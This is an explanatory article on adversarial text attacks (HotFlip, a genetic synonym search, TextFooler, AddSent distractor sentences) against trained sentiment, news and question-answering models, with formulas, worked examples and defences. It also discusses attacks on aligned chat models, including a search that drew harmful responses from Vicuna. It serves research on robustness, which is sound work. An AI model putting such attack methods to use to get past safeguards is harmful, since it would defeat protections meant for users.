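# Adversarial attacks on question answering, sentiment analysis and document classification, and their limited success on aligned language models

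## The tasks, the attacks and the claim about aligned models

An adversarial attack on a language-processing system is a deliberate change to a text that leads the system to answer wrongly where it would otherwise have answered correctly. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, trace the practice back to attacks on spam filters in 2004 and 2005. Interest grew from 2017, when neural networks were doing well on standard reading tests and researchers began to ask how much those scores meant. Their attacks mostly went after systems that answer questions about a passage, judge the sentiment of a review or sort documents by subject. In a paper about chat models, which developers train to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, wrote that such attacks had had little success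 there. They cited experiments by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*

### The three tasks

In extractive question answering, the system receives a passage and a question and must mark the words in the passage that answer it. Most of this work uses the collection from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the correct answer is "gravity". A system can mark too much or too little, so researchers usually score the overlap with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of marked words that belong to the correct answer and the share of the correct answer that was marked. A system that marked "under gravity" would have shares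 of one half and one, for an F1 of two thirds.

Sentiment analysis classifies a text, usually a film or restaurant review, as favourable or unfavourable. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a review containing the words "terrible acting, terrible plot", for which the correct label is negative.

Document classification sorts a whole text into one of several fixed categories. A spam filter, for example, has two. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses a news collection with four categories (World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology), where a report on the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto belongs under World. It also uses a collection in which the system must tell fake news articles from real ones. Sentiment analysis is formally the same problem with two categories,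 so one attack program usually works for both. Many of the papers also cover textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

These early attacks targeted classifiers and question-answering models that had been trained on thousands of labelled examples to do one task and could do no other. Alzantot and colleagues' film-review classifier, for instance, was trained on 25,000 labelled reviews and classified about 90% of new ones correctly.

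### Altering the text and keeping the answer

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, define adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. For text, the definition must also require that the correct answer, as a person would judge it, stays the same. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" will flip a classifier's verdict, but the new verdict is correct.

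Attacks on image classifiers, where the idea of adversarial examples took hold, seldom meet this difficulty. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, so nobody disputes that it still shows the same thing. With text, Alzantot and colleagues write, all changes are perceptible, and replacing a single word can drastically change the meaning of a document. The attacker therefore has to show that the correct answer is still the same. Jin and colleagues set three requirements: people should classify the altered text as they did the original, it should mean the same, and it should read naturally.

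Attack programs can only approximate these conditions. They compare numerical representations of words and sentences, or check that a replacement is the same part of speech, but these checks miss some bad substitutions. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports a survey of 378 people on the output of nine word-based attacks. Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts, compared with 88.78% of the originals. In some of the cases counted as model errors, the alteration probably changed the text's correct answer or made it unclear.

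Word-level attacks replace single words, usually with near-synonyms. In the review above, Alzantot and colleagues' program changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "kids" to "youngsters", and one other word, and the classifier's label changed from negative (78% confidence) to positive (59.8%). Other attacks change individual characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "mood" to "mooP" in the Soweto story, and their classifier's label changed from World to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence.

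Sentence-level attacks add or rewrite whole sentences. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used a passage about American football and a question asking which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The correct answer is John Elway. When they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, the system answered Jeff Dean. A distractor sentence is an added sentence like this one, which resembles an answer to the question but doesn't answer it.

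Jia and Liang point out that the two methods exploit opposite faults. A model fooled by "horrific" is oversensitive, because it treats two texts with the same meaning as different. The Jeff Dean attack works on models that are overstable, which treat the added sentence as though it matched the question even though it concerns a different man, number and game. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to the other. Training a model to ignore small differences in wording might even make it easier to distract.

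### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much of the target model (the model under attack) they need to see. With white-box access the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's error would respond to a slight change in each part of the input. A word cannot change slightly, so Ebrahimi and colleagues use the gradient as a forecast. They represent each character or word as a list of zeros with a single one marking which symbol it is. If *J* is the model's loss (the measure of its error), the estimated effect of replacing symbol *a* with symbol *b* is

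∂*J*/∂*x*_b − ∂*J*/∂*x*_a.

One backward pass through the network gives this number for every possible swap. The attacker then makes the most promising swap and repeats the process.

An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs and has to find effective word substitutions by trial and error. If the outputs include a confidence score, the attacker can keep a substitution that lowers confidence in the correct answer, say from 78% to 70%, and add more until the answer changes. If the model returns only a label, most substitutions appear to do nothing until one changes the label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) still reports success rates above 90% on classification and entailment using labels alone. One of Jia and Liang's methods doesn't query the model at all, but adds a random distractor sentence that human checkers have approved.

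An attacker who cannot query the target can instead build adversarial examples against another model and hope that they also fool the target. This is called transfer, and it worked inconsistently on the old tasks. Jin and colleagues took altered film reviews that had fooled an LSTM network and gave them to BERT, a larger pre-trained model. BERT classified 87.9% of them correctly, compared with 90.9% of ordinary reviews, but attacking BERT directly reduced its accuracy on the film reviews to 13.6%. Transfer was stronger in textual entailment, where examples built against one model reduced another's accuracy to 49.4%.

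An adaptive attack runs its search against the model being tested. The gap between 87.9% and 13.6% shows how much the result can depend on whether the attack is adaptive. This matters particularly for newer models, because the easiest way to test one is to reuse adversarial examples from older models.

### Counting successes

Take an invented case. A classifier reads 1,000 reviews and judges 900 of them correctly. An attack then runs, and the classifier is still right on 180. After-attack accuracy is the share of all the inputs that the model still gets right, here 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turned into errors:

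(900 − 180) / 900 = 80%.

The 100 reviews that the classifier misjudged before the attack do not count as successes. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) adopts this definition for that reason, and Alzantot and colleagues get the same effect by sampling only reviews that their model first judged correctly. The formula also matches the 97.8% success rate that Jin and colleagues report for an attack that cut an LSTM's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 96.0% to 2.1%.

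Other papers define the success rate differently. *TextDecepter* (2020), another labels-only attack, uses the difference between the two accuracies, which is 72 points in the invented case. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divides wrong predictions by the total number of adversarial examples. That gives 80% if the attack runs on the 900 reviews and 82% if it runs on all 1,000. The differences between these definitions are small here but grow when the model was already inaccurate before the attack.

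A success rate also depends on the limits set on the attack. Alzantot and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it had to change more than 20% of a review's words or ran past 20 rounds of search, and they note that a looser limit would raise the success rate but lower the quality of the texts. No search tries every permitted alteration. A twenty-word review with five permitted synonyms for each word has 6^20 possible versions, or more than three quadrillion. Because a search can miss versions that fool the model, robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model gets right under every permitted alteration, can be lower than after-attack accuracy but never higher.

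### Aligned models and the claim

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. Carlini and colleagues explain that at this stage it follows instructions poorly, probably because such text contains few instructions paired with answers, and that it reproduces the abuse and prejudice in its training data. Developers then use instruction tuning, which gives the model many tasks described in words and adjusts it towards good responses. Next, they train it on human feedback. Annotators say which responses they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. The resulting aligned model follows users' instructions but refuses some requests. It can also handle the old tasks, since a user can paste in a review and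 ask whether it is favourable. Neither kind of training targets synonym swaps or distractor sentences, so any resistance to them would be largely a by-product.

In a survey of related work, Zou and colleagues list earlier attacks on question answering, document classification and sentiment analysis, as well as attacks that draw toxic text out of a model. Citing Carlini and colleagues, they describe the success of these attacks on aligned models as "quite limited". Carlini and Nasr co-wrote both papers, so Zou and colleagues are unlikely to have misunderstood the earlier one. Their claim about limited success can still be read in two ways, though.

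The claim about aligned models can be read in two ways. On the task reading, the old attacks rarely make an aligned model get the old tasks wrong. It still calls the film with the horrific plot a bad one, and it still names John Elway. On the harm reading, the search methods behind those attacks rarely make an aligned model produce harmful text. A model could have one of these properties without the other. For example, it might refuse every dangerous request and still misjudge reviews.

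The cited experiments test only whether attacks can make aligned models produce harmful output. Carlini and colleagues write that, because aligned models are general-purpose, they look for inputs that cause harmful behaviour rather than "misclassification". They counted an attack as successful when a chosen toxic word appeared in the output, and they asked no model to judge a review or find an answer in a passage. One of the search programs they ran generalises the method of *HotFlip*, but they did not try Alzantot and colleagues' synonym swaps or Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. They also cautioned that the failure of these searches did not prove the models were robust. The main result of Zou and colleagues' own paper is a stronger search, which drew harmful responses from the aligned model Vicuna on 99 of 100 requests.

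The two readings need different tests. A misclassified review counts against a model only if the attack has preserved the review's meaning, and Zou and colleagues remark that fooling a text classifier with uninterpretable junk text hardly amounts to breaking it. That constraint doesn't apply to harmful output. No wording of a request should produce it, so the attacker may add any gibberish that works. Harmful output is harder to score, however. Reviews come with labels, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that researchers can measure robustness on classification fairly objectively with standard datasets, whereas early tests of harmful output relied on string matching or human labelling. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacking and defending language models has become harder to define and evaluate,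 adds that a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure. The attack success rate for harmful output is the share of attempts that produce it, and someone has to decide what qualifies. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt by the model to carry out the request as a success. An 80% success rate on harmful requests therefore doesn't measure the same thing as an 80% success rate on reviews.

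Testing the task reading requires experiments that give aligned models altered reviews, news stories or passages with a known correct answer. Searches for prompts that draw out abuse or dangerous instructions provide evidence on the harm reading. Zou and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their collection of harmful requests with benchmarks that aim to fool models on sentiment analysis and entailment. Tests of the search programs matter to both readings, because a program that misses errors known to exist will have a low success rate whatever its target.

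## Replacing words: experiments on trained sentiment and document classifiers

Attacks have had limited success on aligned models compared with their record elsewhere, which comes mostly from trained classifiers. Word-level attacks on these classifiers turned most correct answers into errors, often by changing a small part of the text. Three search methods from 2017 to 2019 set the pattern for most later work. HotFlip uses the target model's gradients to choose its swaps. A genetic algorithm improves a set of altered texts over many rounds. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to the model's answer and tries to replace those first.

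### Estimating swaps from the gradient

Ebrahimi and colleagues first wrote HotFlip for classifiers that read text one character at a time. It applies the gradient estimate described earlier to every position in the text and looks for the swap with the largest expected rise in the loss *J*:

max over *i*, *j*, *b* of [ ∂*J*/∂*x*_ij(*b*) − ∂*J*/∂*x*_ij(*a*) ].

Here *i* is the word, *j* is the position of the character in that word, *a* is the current character and *b* is its replacement. Inserting a character counts as several swaps, because the rest of the word moves one place to the right. Deletion works the same way, except that the rest of the word moves left.

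The estimate can be wrong because it extrapolates from the slope of the loss at the original text, whereas a real swap is a full jump to a different text. But it requires far less computation than exact measurement. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, measuring the effect of every possible swap exactly would take nearly 14,000 runs of the classifier, while HotFlip estimates all of them from one forward and one backward pass.

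One swap is often not enough, so HotFlip uses a beam search to find swaps that work well together. It keeps the ten most promising altered texts, recomputes the gradient for each, adds further swaps and again keeps the best ten. It scores each altered text by summing the estimates for the swaps that led to it. Recomputing the gradient after every swap keeps an early misjudgement from distorting later estimates.

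Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, which has four categories, using a character-level classifier that mislabeled 8.27% of unaltered stories. The attack could change at most 10% of a story's characters and could not turn one real word into another, since that is more likely to change the meaning. Even when the researchers counted only wrong labels with at least 90% confidence, the beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories. When they required only 50% confidence, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about ten in a story of 240. An attack that queried the classifier with random character changes, without access to its gradients, did clearly worse.

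Part of the explanation is that a character-level model builds its representation of any string, even a word it has never seen, from the letters. A misspelling that a person would understand can therefore end up closer to some other word than to the original, and in effect be treated as a different word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words in the model's representation were "moral" and "coral". For "taln", a misspelling of "talk", they were "tall" and "tale".

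The same method did far less damage when applied to whole words. The researchers attacked a sentiment classifier trained on single sentences from film reviews and accepted a replacement only if it was close in meaning and the same part of speech. They found 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, about 2% of the sentences that the classifier had classified correctly. In one of the odder examples, a sentence called "Enigma" a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Changing "good" to "terrific" reversed the classifier's prediction, although the sentence was still plainly hostile to the film.

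The 2% figure is an early example of a word-level attack having limited success, in this case against an ordinary trained classifier. The next two methods show that the figure reflects tight limits on the attack at least as much as any strength in the model.

### A genetic search over near-synonyms

Alzantot and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees the model's label and confidence scores but not its gradients. The core of their program is a routine called Perturb, which replaces one word. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms and skipping common articles and prepositions. It then finds up to eight neighbours of that word in a table of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Ordinary word vectors can also place opposites close together, so the researchers used vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together.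 A language model ranks the candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words, and Perturb keeps the best four. It then queries the target model and inserts the candidate that most raises the score of the wrong label.

The genetic algorithm applies this routine to a population of 60 texts:

1. Perturb runs 60 times on the original, which gives 60 slightly different versions.
2. The program measures the fitness of each version, meaning the probability that the target model assigns to the wrong label. If the fittest version already gets the wrong label, the search ends.
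3. Otherwise the fittest version goes into the next generation unchanged. To fill the other 59 places, the program draws pairs of parents, with fitter texts more likely to be drawn.
4. Crossover combines each pair into a child by taking every word at random from one parent or the other.
5. Mutation applies Perturb once more to the child, and the new generation goes back to step 2.

Crossover can combine useful substitutions from different versions of a text. If one version of a review reads "horrific acting, terrible plot" and another reads "terrible acting, awful plot", their child might read "horrific acting, awful plot", with both changes. To test whether the genetic algorithm improved on a simpler method, Alzantot and colleagues also ran an attack that applied Perturb repeatedly to a single text. On IMDB film reviews, the simpler attack succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19% of the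 words, while the genetic algorithm succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7%.

That result comes from 1,000 reviews that their LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word) had classified correctly. It had labeled one of them negative with only 50.53% confidence, and replacing "trite" with "petty" was enough to change the label to positive. For others, its initial confidence was 78%. On textual entailment, the algorithm succeeded on 70% of 500 sentence pairs and changed 23% of the words in the sentence it was allowed to alter. In one pair, the premise describes a runner striving for the finish line. The classifier correctly found that "A runner wants to head for the finish line" follows from it, but labeled the two sentences contradictory when "runner" was changed to "racer".

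The search requires a lot of computation. A full run of 20 generations, with 60 texts per generation and four candidates per substitution, involves roughly 5,000 queries. A successful attack on a film review took 43.5 seconds on average with one graphics processor.

### TextFooler

Jin and colleagues reduced the cost by deciding first which words were worth changing. Their program, TextFooler, also needs the model's confidence scores. It deletes each word in turn and records how the scores move. Write *F*_Y(*X*) for the score that the model gives to label Y on text *X*, and *X*∖*w* for the text without word *w*. If the model still answers Y after the deletion, the importance of the word is the drop in that score:

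*I*(*w*) = *F*_Y(*X*) − *F*_Y(*X*∖*w*).

If the deletion changes the answer to some other label Z, the rise in the score for Z counts as well:

*I*(*w*) = [*F*_Y(*X*) − *F*_Y(*X*∖*w*)] + [*F*_Z(*X*∖*w*) − *F*_Z(*X*)].

TextFooler then works down the list from the most important word, skipping function words such as "the" and "when". For each word it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that are a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and checks that the new text is similar enough to the original, using a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Only candidates that pass go to the target model. If any of them changes the model's answer, TextFooler picks the one that leaves the text most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label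 and moves on to the next word.

Here is a run on an invented review with invented scores: "The plot is dull and the acting feels lifeless." The classifier correctly calls it negative, with a score of 0.92 against 0.08 for positive. The deletions give these results, leaving out the function words:

| Word deleted | Negative score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| lifeless | 0.45 (label becomes positive) | 0.94 |
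| dull | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| feels | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| acting | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| plot | 0.91 | 0.01 |

The second formula applies to "lifeless", whose score is the 0.47 fall in the negative score plus the 0.47 rise in the positive one. TextFooler starts with this word. Suppose its candidates are "death", "extinct", "soulless" and "inanimate". It rejects "death" because it is a noun and "extinct" because it makes the sentence too different from the original. "Soulless" leaves the negative score at 0.90 and "inanimate" lowers it to 0.61, so the program keeps "inanimate" and goes on to "dull". The negative score is 0.68 with "boring", 0.44 with "drab" and 0.40 with "monotonous". Both "drab" and "monotonous" change the answer, and TextFooler chooses "drab" because it leaves the sentence closer to the original, even though "monotonous" lowers the score further. The classifier now labels "The plot is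 drab and the acting feels inanimate" as positive. The program has changed two of nine words and used 15 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and five for the candidates.

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test texts from each of five collections. The strongest model they attacked was BERT, which first learns from large amounts of ordinary text. Researchers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples of one task. The second-to-last column below gives a rough number of words changed per text, calculated by multiplying the average share of words changed by the average text length.

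| Collection | Average words | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Approximate number | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (single-sentence film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 3 | 166 |
| AG's News (topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 9 | 357 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 21 | 827 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 13 | 1,134 |
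| Fake news (real or fake) | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 104 | 4,403 |

Older kinds of network did even worse. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3% for an LSTM and from 89.2% to zero for a convolutional network, which looks for short word patterns. On fake news, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier mistake a real article for a fake one but much harder to do the reverse, a difference the average doesn't show.

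The attack's success depended heavily on which words it replaced. When the researchers chose words at random instead of ranking them, while changing the same share of the text, BERT's after-attack accuracy was 68.3% rather than 11.5% on the short film reviews, and 80.8% rather than 12.5% on news. So BERT coped fairly well with synonyms in general but failed on particular synonyms in particular places, which an attacker had to look for.

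Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, to detect spam text messages, which it did with 98.75% accuracy. They applied a fixed series of edits to a small set of spam messages, such as writing "netw0rk cust0mer", adding stray spaces and ending with "Thanks for your time." None of the edits made the classifier accept a spam message as genuine. The researchers chose these edits for teaching and did not optimise them against the model, so the result is little evidence of how DistilBERT would fare against an attack that searches for the model's errors, such as TextFooler.

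The similarity check, by contrast, limited the attack only slightly. Without it, BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB and from 11.5% to 6.2% on the short reviews. The check prevents some bad substitutions. In a sentence about computer-animated faces that are "very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "diction" without the check and with "affective" when the check was on. Neither is a good synonym, and human raters have to judge whether such texts keep their meaning.

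### Why long texts need a smaller share of changes

TextFooler changed about one word in six on the short film reviews and about one in sixteen on IMDB, where the task is the same but the reviews are more than ten times as long. Jin and colleagues observe that only some words strongly influence a classifier's prediction. Long reviews contain plenty of plot summary and other material that hardly affects the prediction, which adds length without adding much to what the attacker has to change. The percentage therefore falls even though the number of changed words rises, here from about three to about thirteen.

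A longer text also gives the attacker more possible changes to choose from. Alzantot and colleagues cut film reviews to 100 words and let their program change at most 20% of the words, or twenty. In entailment sentences, which average nine words, it could change at most 25%, or two words. If every word had four acceptable replacements, a nine-word sentence would have 612 altered versions, while a 100-word review would have more than 10^32 with exactly twenty changes. Alzantot and colleagues attribute their lower success rate on entailment to sentence length. Their simpler attack, which applied Perturb repeatedly, never succeeded on entailment within these limits.

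Length only partly explains how much of a text TextFooler had to change. News stories are twice as long as the short reviews, yet it had to change a larger share of their words. Many of the words in a news story probably indicate its subject (a match report names teams, players and scores), so replacing a few leaves others that still do. Yelp reviews are shorter than IMDB reviews but needed more words changed per review. The classifier was more accurate on Yelp before the attack, and Jin and colleagues found that more accurate models were generally harder to attack.

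Differences in review length complicate comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues compare TextFooler's result on an IMDB LSTM (99.7% success with 5.1% of words changed) with Alzantot and colleagues' (97% with 14.7%). TextFooler changed fewer words, but the difference is much smaller than the threefold gap in percentages suggests, because 14.7% of a review cut to 100 words is at most 15 words, while 5.1% of an average uncut review is about 11. Its clearer advantage was in the number of queries, which averaged 666 on that model.

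### Other sources of replacement words, and a common toolkit

Later attacks mostly kept this outline and changed one part of it. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack, usually known as PWWS, that takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. PWWS decides which words to replace first by combining how much the model relies on a word with how far the word's best synonym shifts the model's score. TextFooler ranks words only by how much the model relies on them. PWWS therefore leaves until later the words that matter a lot to the model but have no synonym that shifts its score.

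A fixed list of synonyms offers the same replacements whatever the context. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used BERT to propose replacements instead. BERT is trained on ordinary text to predict hidden words from the words around them, so its suggestions tend to fit the sentence. They used it to attack other copies of BERT trained as classifiers, and reported higher success with fewer changes than earlier attacks.

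A word that fits the sentence may not mean the same as the original, though. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, point out that if "love" is masked in "I love this movie", BERT may well suggest "hate". Their attack gives BERT both the original sentence and the masked one, then filters the suggestions by similarity to the original word. On IMDB, it reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 9.5% by changing 4.2% of the words, while TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% by changing 6.1%. They also report that, among older attacks on an IMDB LSTM, PWWS reduced accuracy to 2.0% by changing 3.38% of the words, and the genetic algorithm reduced it to 3.0% by changing 14.7%.

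*TextBugger* (2018) mixes near-synonyms with small misspellings, such as a dropped letter or two swapped neighbouring letters. It has white-box and black-box versions. Its main contribution was to test commercial text-analysis services, including ones from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, on sentiment analysis and the detection of toxic content. The attack made these services misclassify texts too, and some altered texts that the researchers had built against their own models transferred to them. Most other experiments attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, so careless training could account for some of the weakness. The commercial systems had other developers and, presumably, other training data, but they were still classifiers.

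By 2020 there were many attacks, each with its own code, data and target models, which made them hard to compare. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 16 of them in one toolkit, *TextAttack*, and describe every attack as a combination of four parts. The goal function defines success, for example any wrong label. The transformation generates possible changes, and the constraints rule some of them out. The search method decides which changes to try and in what order. TextFooler, for example, replaces words with near-synonyms from word vectors, checks word similarity, part of speech and sentence similarity, and searches in order of word importance. In one of their examples, a BERT classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but labels it negative with 100% confidence when "Perfect" is changed to "Spotless".

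The success rate against a given model depends heavily on the attack. Against BERT, the toolkit's TextFooler succeeded on 88.7% of short film reviews and 79.5% of news stories, while the genetic algorithm succeeded on 40.7% and 18.1%. On IMDB, TextFooler's success rate was 100% and the genetic algorithm's was 46.7%, though the sample was only 100 reviews because some searches took days. Someone who had tried only the genetic algorithm on the news classifier could have concluded that word-level attacks had limited success against BERT.

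The genetic algorithm also did worse in the toolkit than in the original paper. Against an IMDB LSTM, it succeeded 73.0% of the time instead of 97.0% and changed 4.0% of words instead of 14.7%. Morris and colleagues expected a lower success rate because they used a faster version with a stricter check on whether a replacement fits its context. The toolkit's word-level HotFlip, which also limits the number of words it may change, lowered an LSTM sentiment classifier's accuracy from 77.30% to 64.57%, while TextFooler lowered it to 2.23%. A model can therefore resist a tightly limited attack and fail almost completely against a looser one, which fits the 41 examples that Ebrahimi and colleagues found with one or two swaps.

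### Retraining on the altered texts

One way to defend a classifier is adversarial training, which adds the altered texts it misclassifies to its training data with the correct labels. Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial examples from their film-review training set, added them to the original 25,000 reviews and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of the added examples correctly but was no harder to attack on the test set than the original model, apparently because it had learned those 1,000 texts without learning anything general about synonyms.

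Other experiments found some benefit from training on adversarial examples. When Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data, the model's accuracy under attack on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and TextFooler had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. Ren and colleagues also report that training on their altered texts made models more robust.

The largest early gain in robustness came from training on HotFlip's examples. HotFlip is fast enough to generate new examples against the current model throughout training. This reduced the attack's success rate on the news classifier from 98.16% to 69.32% and slightly lowered the error rate on ordinary stories, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on random character changes had almost no effect, leaving the attack's success rate at 95.63%. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to a mismatch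 between the attacks used in training and testing. During training, HotFlip made all its swaps at once to save time, while the test attack used the full beam search.

Fresh examples may explain why HotFlip's training helped and Alzantot and colleagues' did not, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two experiments also differ in the model, the task and the number of examples. When Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on regularly updated TextFooler examples, its accuracy under that attack rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 77.30% to 61.85%.

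None of these experiments produced a classifier that could withstand the attack it was trained against. Other methods can prove robustness to a given set of substitutions by deriving a guarantee that covers the whole set at once, without trying each combination.

### The same attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these programs to test trained classifiers. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) evaluated a new defence with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, all run from the TextAttack toolkit. They chose these attacks partly because the toolkit offers little support for more recent methods, and they cite thirteen papers from 2022 to 2024 to support the choice. Using the same three attacks makes results comparable from year to year, but a defence that does well against them may still be untested against newer ones.

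The attacks are still effective. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and it classified 92.09% of the full test set correctly. TextFooler reduced that to 6.32%, PWWS to 13.78% and TextBugger to 30.37%. Wang and colleagues' defence removes the dominant direction from the model's internal representation of each sentence, on the theory that adversarial changes exploit it. With this defence, accuracy under TextFooler was 30.37%, the best of the eleven versions they compared on SST-2, but TextFooler still turned two thirds of the correct answers into errors. They also tried the older remedy of adding up to four altered versions of each sentence to the training data, and found that the benefit levelled off.

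Other researchers try to detect altered texts instead of making the classifier withstand them. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained to spot replaced words. It hides the five most suspicious words and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes sharply. The tests used altered texts from TextFooler, PWWS and two related attacks against BERT classifiers for IMDB, Yelp and AG's News. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary texts, the method caught 97.5% of TextFooler's altered news stories. One of these had turned "fraud squad chief" into "hoax battalion leiter", which suggests why detection can be so easy. However, the altered texts came from an existing collection, and the attacks that produced them had to fool only BERT, not the detector. An adaptive attack would look for substitutions that fool both.

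These experiments show that errors of this kind exist, and are common, in models trained on one labelled dataset. Each successful attack produces a specific text that a specific model gets wrong, provided that the changes preserve the correct answer. The same text may not cause errors in other models, because the search uses the target's own scores to choose each substitution and so tailors the words to that target. A classifier trained only on 25,000 film reviews may also rely on accidental patterns in that collection, such as a word that happens to appear mostly in favourable reviews, and a model with different training need not rely on the same patterns.

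Newer and larger models do not necessarily hold up better against TextFooler. On the short film reviews, the attack left BERT with 11.5% accuracy and a less accurate LSTM with 3.1%. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a generative language model from 2024, on SST-2, and TextFooler reduced its accuracy from 93.47% to 5.66%, slightly below BERT's 6.32%. Qwen2.5 was slightly more accurate than BERT on ordinary sentences and did a few points better under the other two attacks.

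Using a more recent model therefore added little resistance once researchers had fine-tuned it to classify a single dataset. Fine-tuning might create the weakness by teaching the model to rely on whichever words best predict the labels in that dataset. Or the weakness might already be present in the language model, in which case it would also appear when a user simply asks the model to judge a review. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because every model in it had been fine-tuned.

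## Adding text: experiments on trained question-answering systems

Question-answering systems trained on SQuAD were as fragile as the classifiers, even when an attack kept every word of the original passage. In 2017 the best system had an F1 score of 84.7, and people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang doubted that such systems read nearly as well as people do and suspected that many were matching keywords. They therefore added a sentence to each passage that would mislead a keyword matcher but not a careful reader.

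F1 gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues ignore punctuation and articles when they compute it, and they count the best match when annotators gave several correct answers. A system's score is the average over all questions, usually multiplied by 100. Jia and Liang take the same average over the altered passages, which serves as the after-attack accuracy.

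### How AddSent builds a distractor sentence

Their main attack, AddSent, starts from the question. One of their examples is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program changes what the question asks about. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with a nearby word in a table of word vectors. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
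2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose one fake answer for each. For this type, a proper noun that the software had not recognised as a named entity, the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 handwritten grammar rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
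4. Five crowd workers each correct the grammar. Three others then throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer, which leaves at most five approved sentences.

AddSent then tries each approved sentence on the target model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This requires black-box access and only a few queries. If the program finds no word to change, or the crowd workers approve no sentence, the passage stays unchanged. The scores under attack therefore include some questions with no added sentence.

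The added sentence goes at the end of the passage. At the beginning, it would sit where readers expect a topic sentence, and in the middle, it could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

### Why these sentences exploit overstability

An attacker who swaps synonyms has to keep the meaning of the text. AddSent avoids this problem by changing the meaning on purpose. An added statement about NBC's foreign distribution can't answer a question about ABC's domestic distribution, so the correct answer stays the same.

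The attack works if the model misses the difference between the added sentence and one that answers the question. An overstable model fails to react to a change that matters, whereas an oversensitive model reacts to one that shouldn't, such as replacing "terrible" with "horrific". Jia and Liang illustrate overstability with "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". The two sentences share seven of their nine words but describe different people and years. A model that mostly counts shared words will accept either as an answer to "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?"

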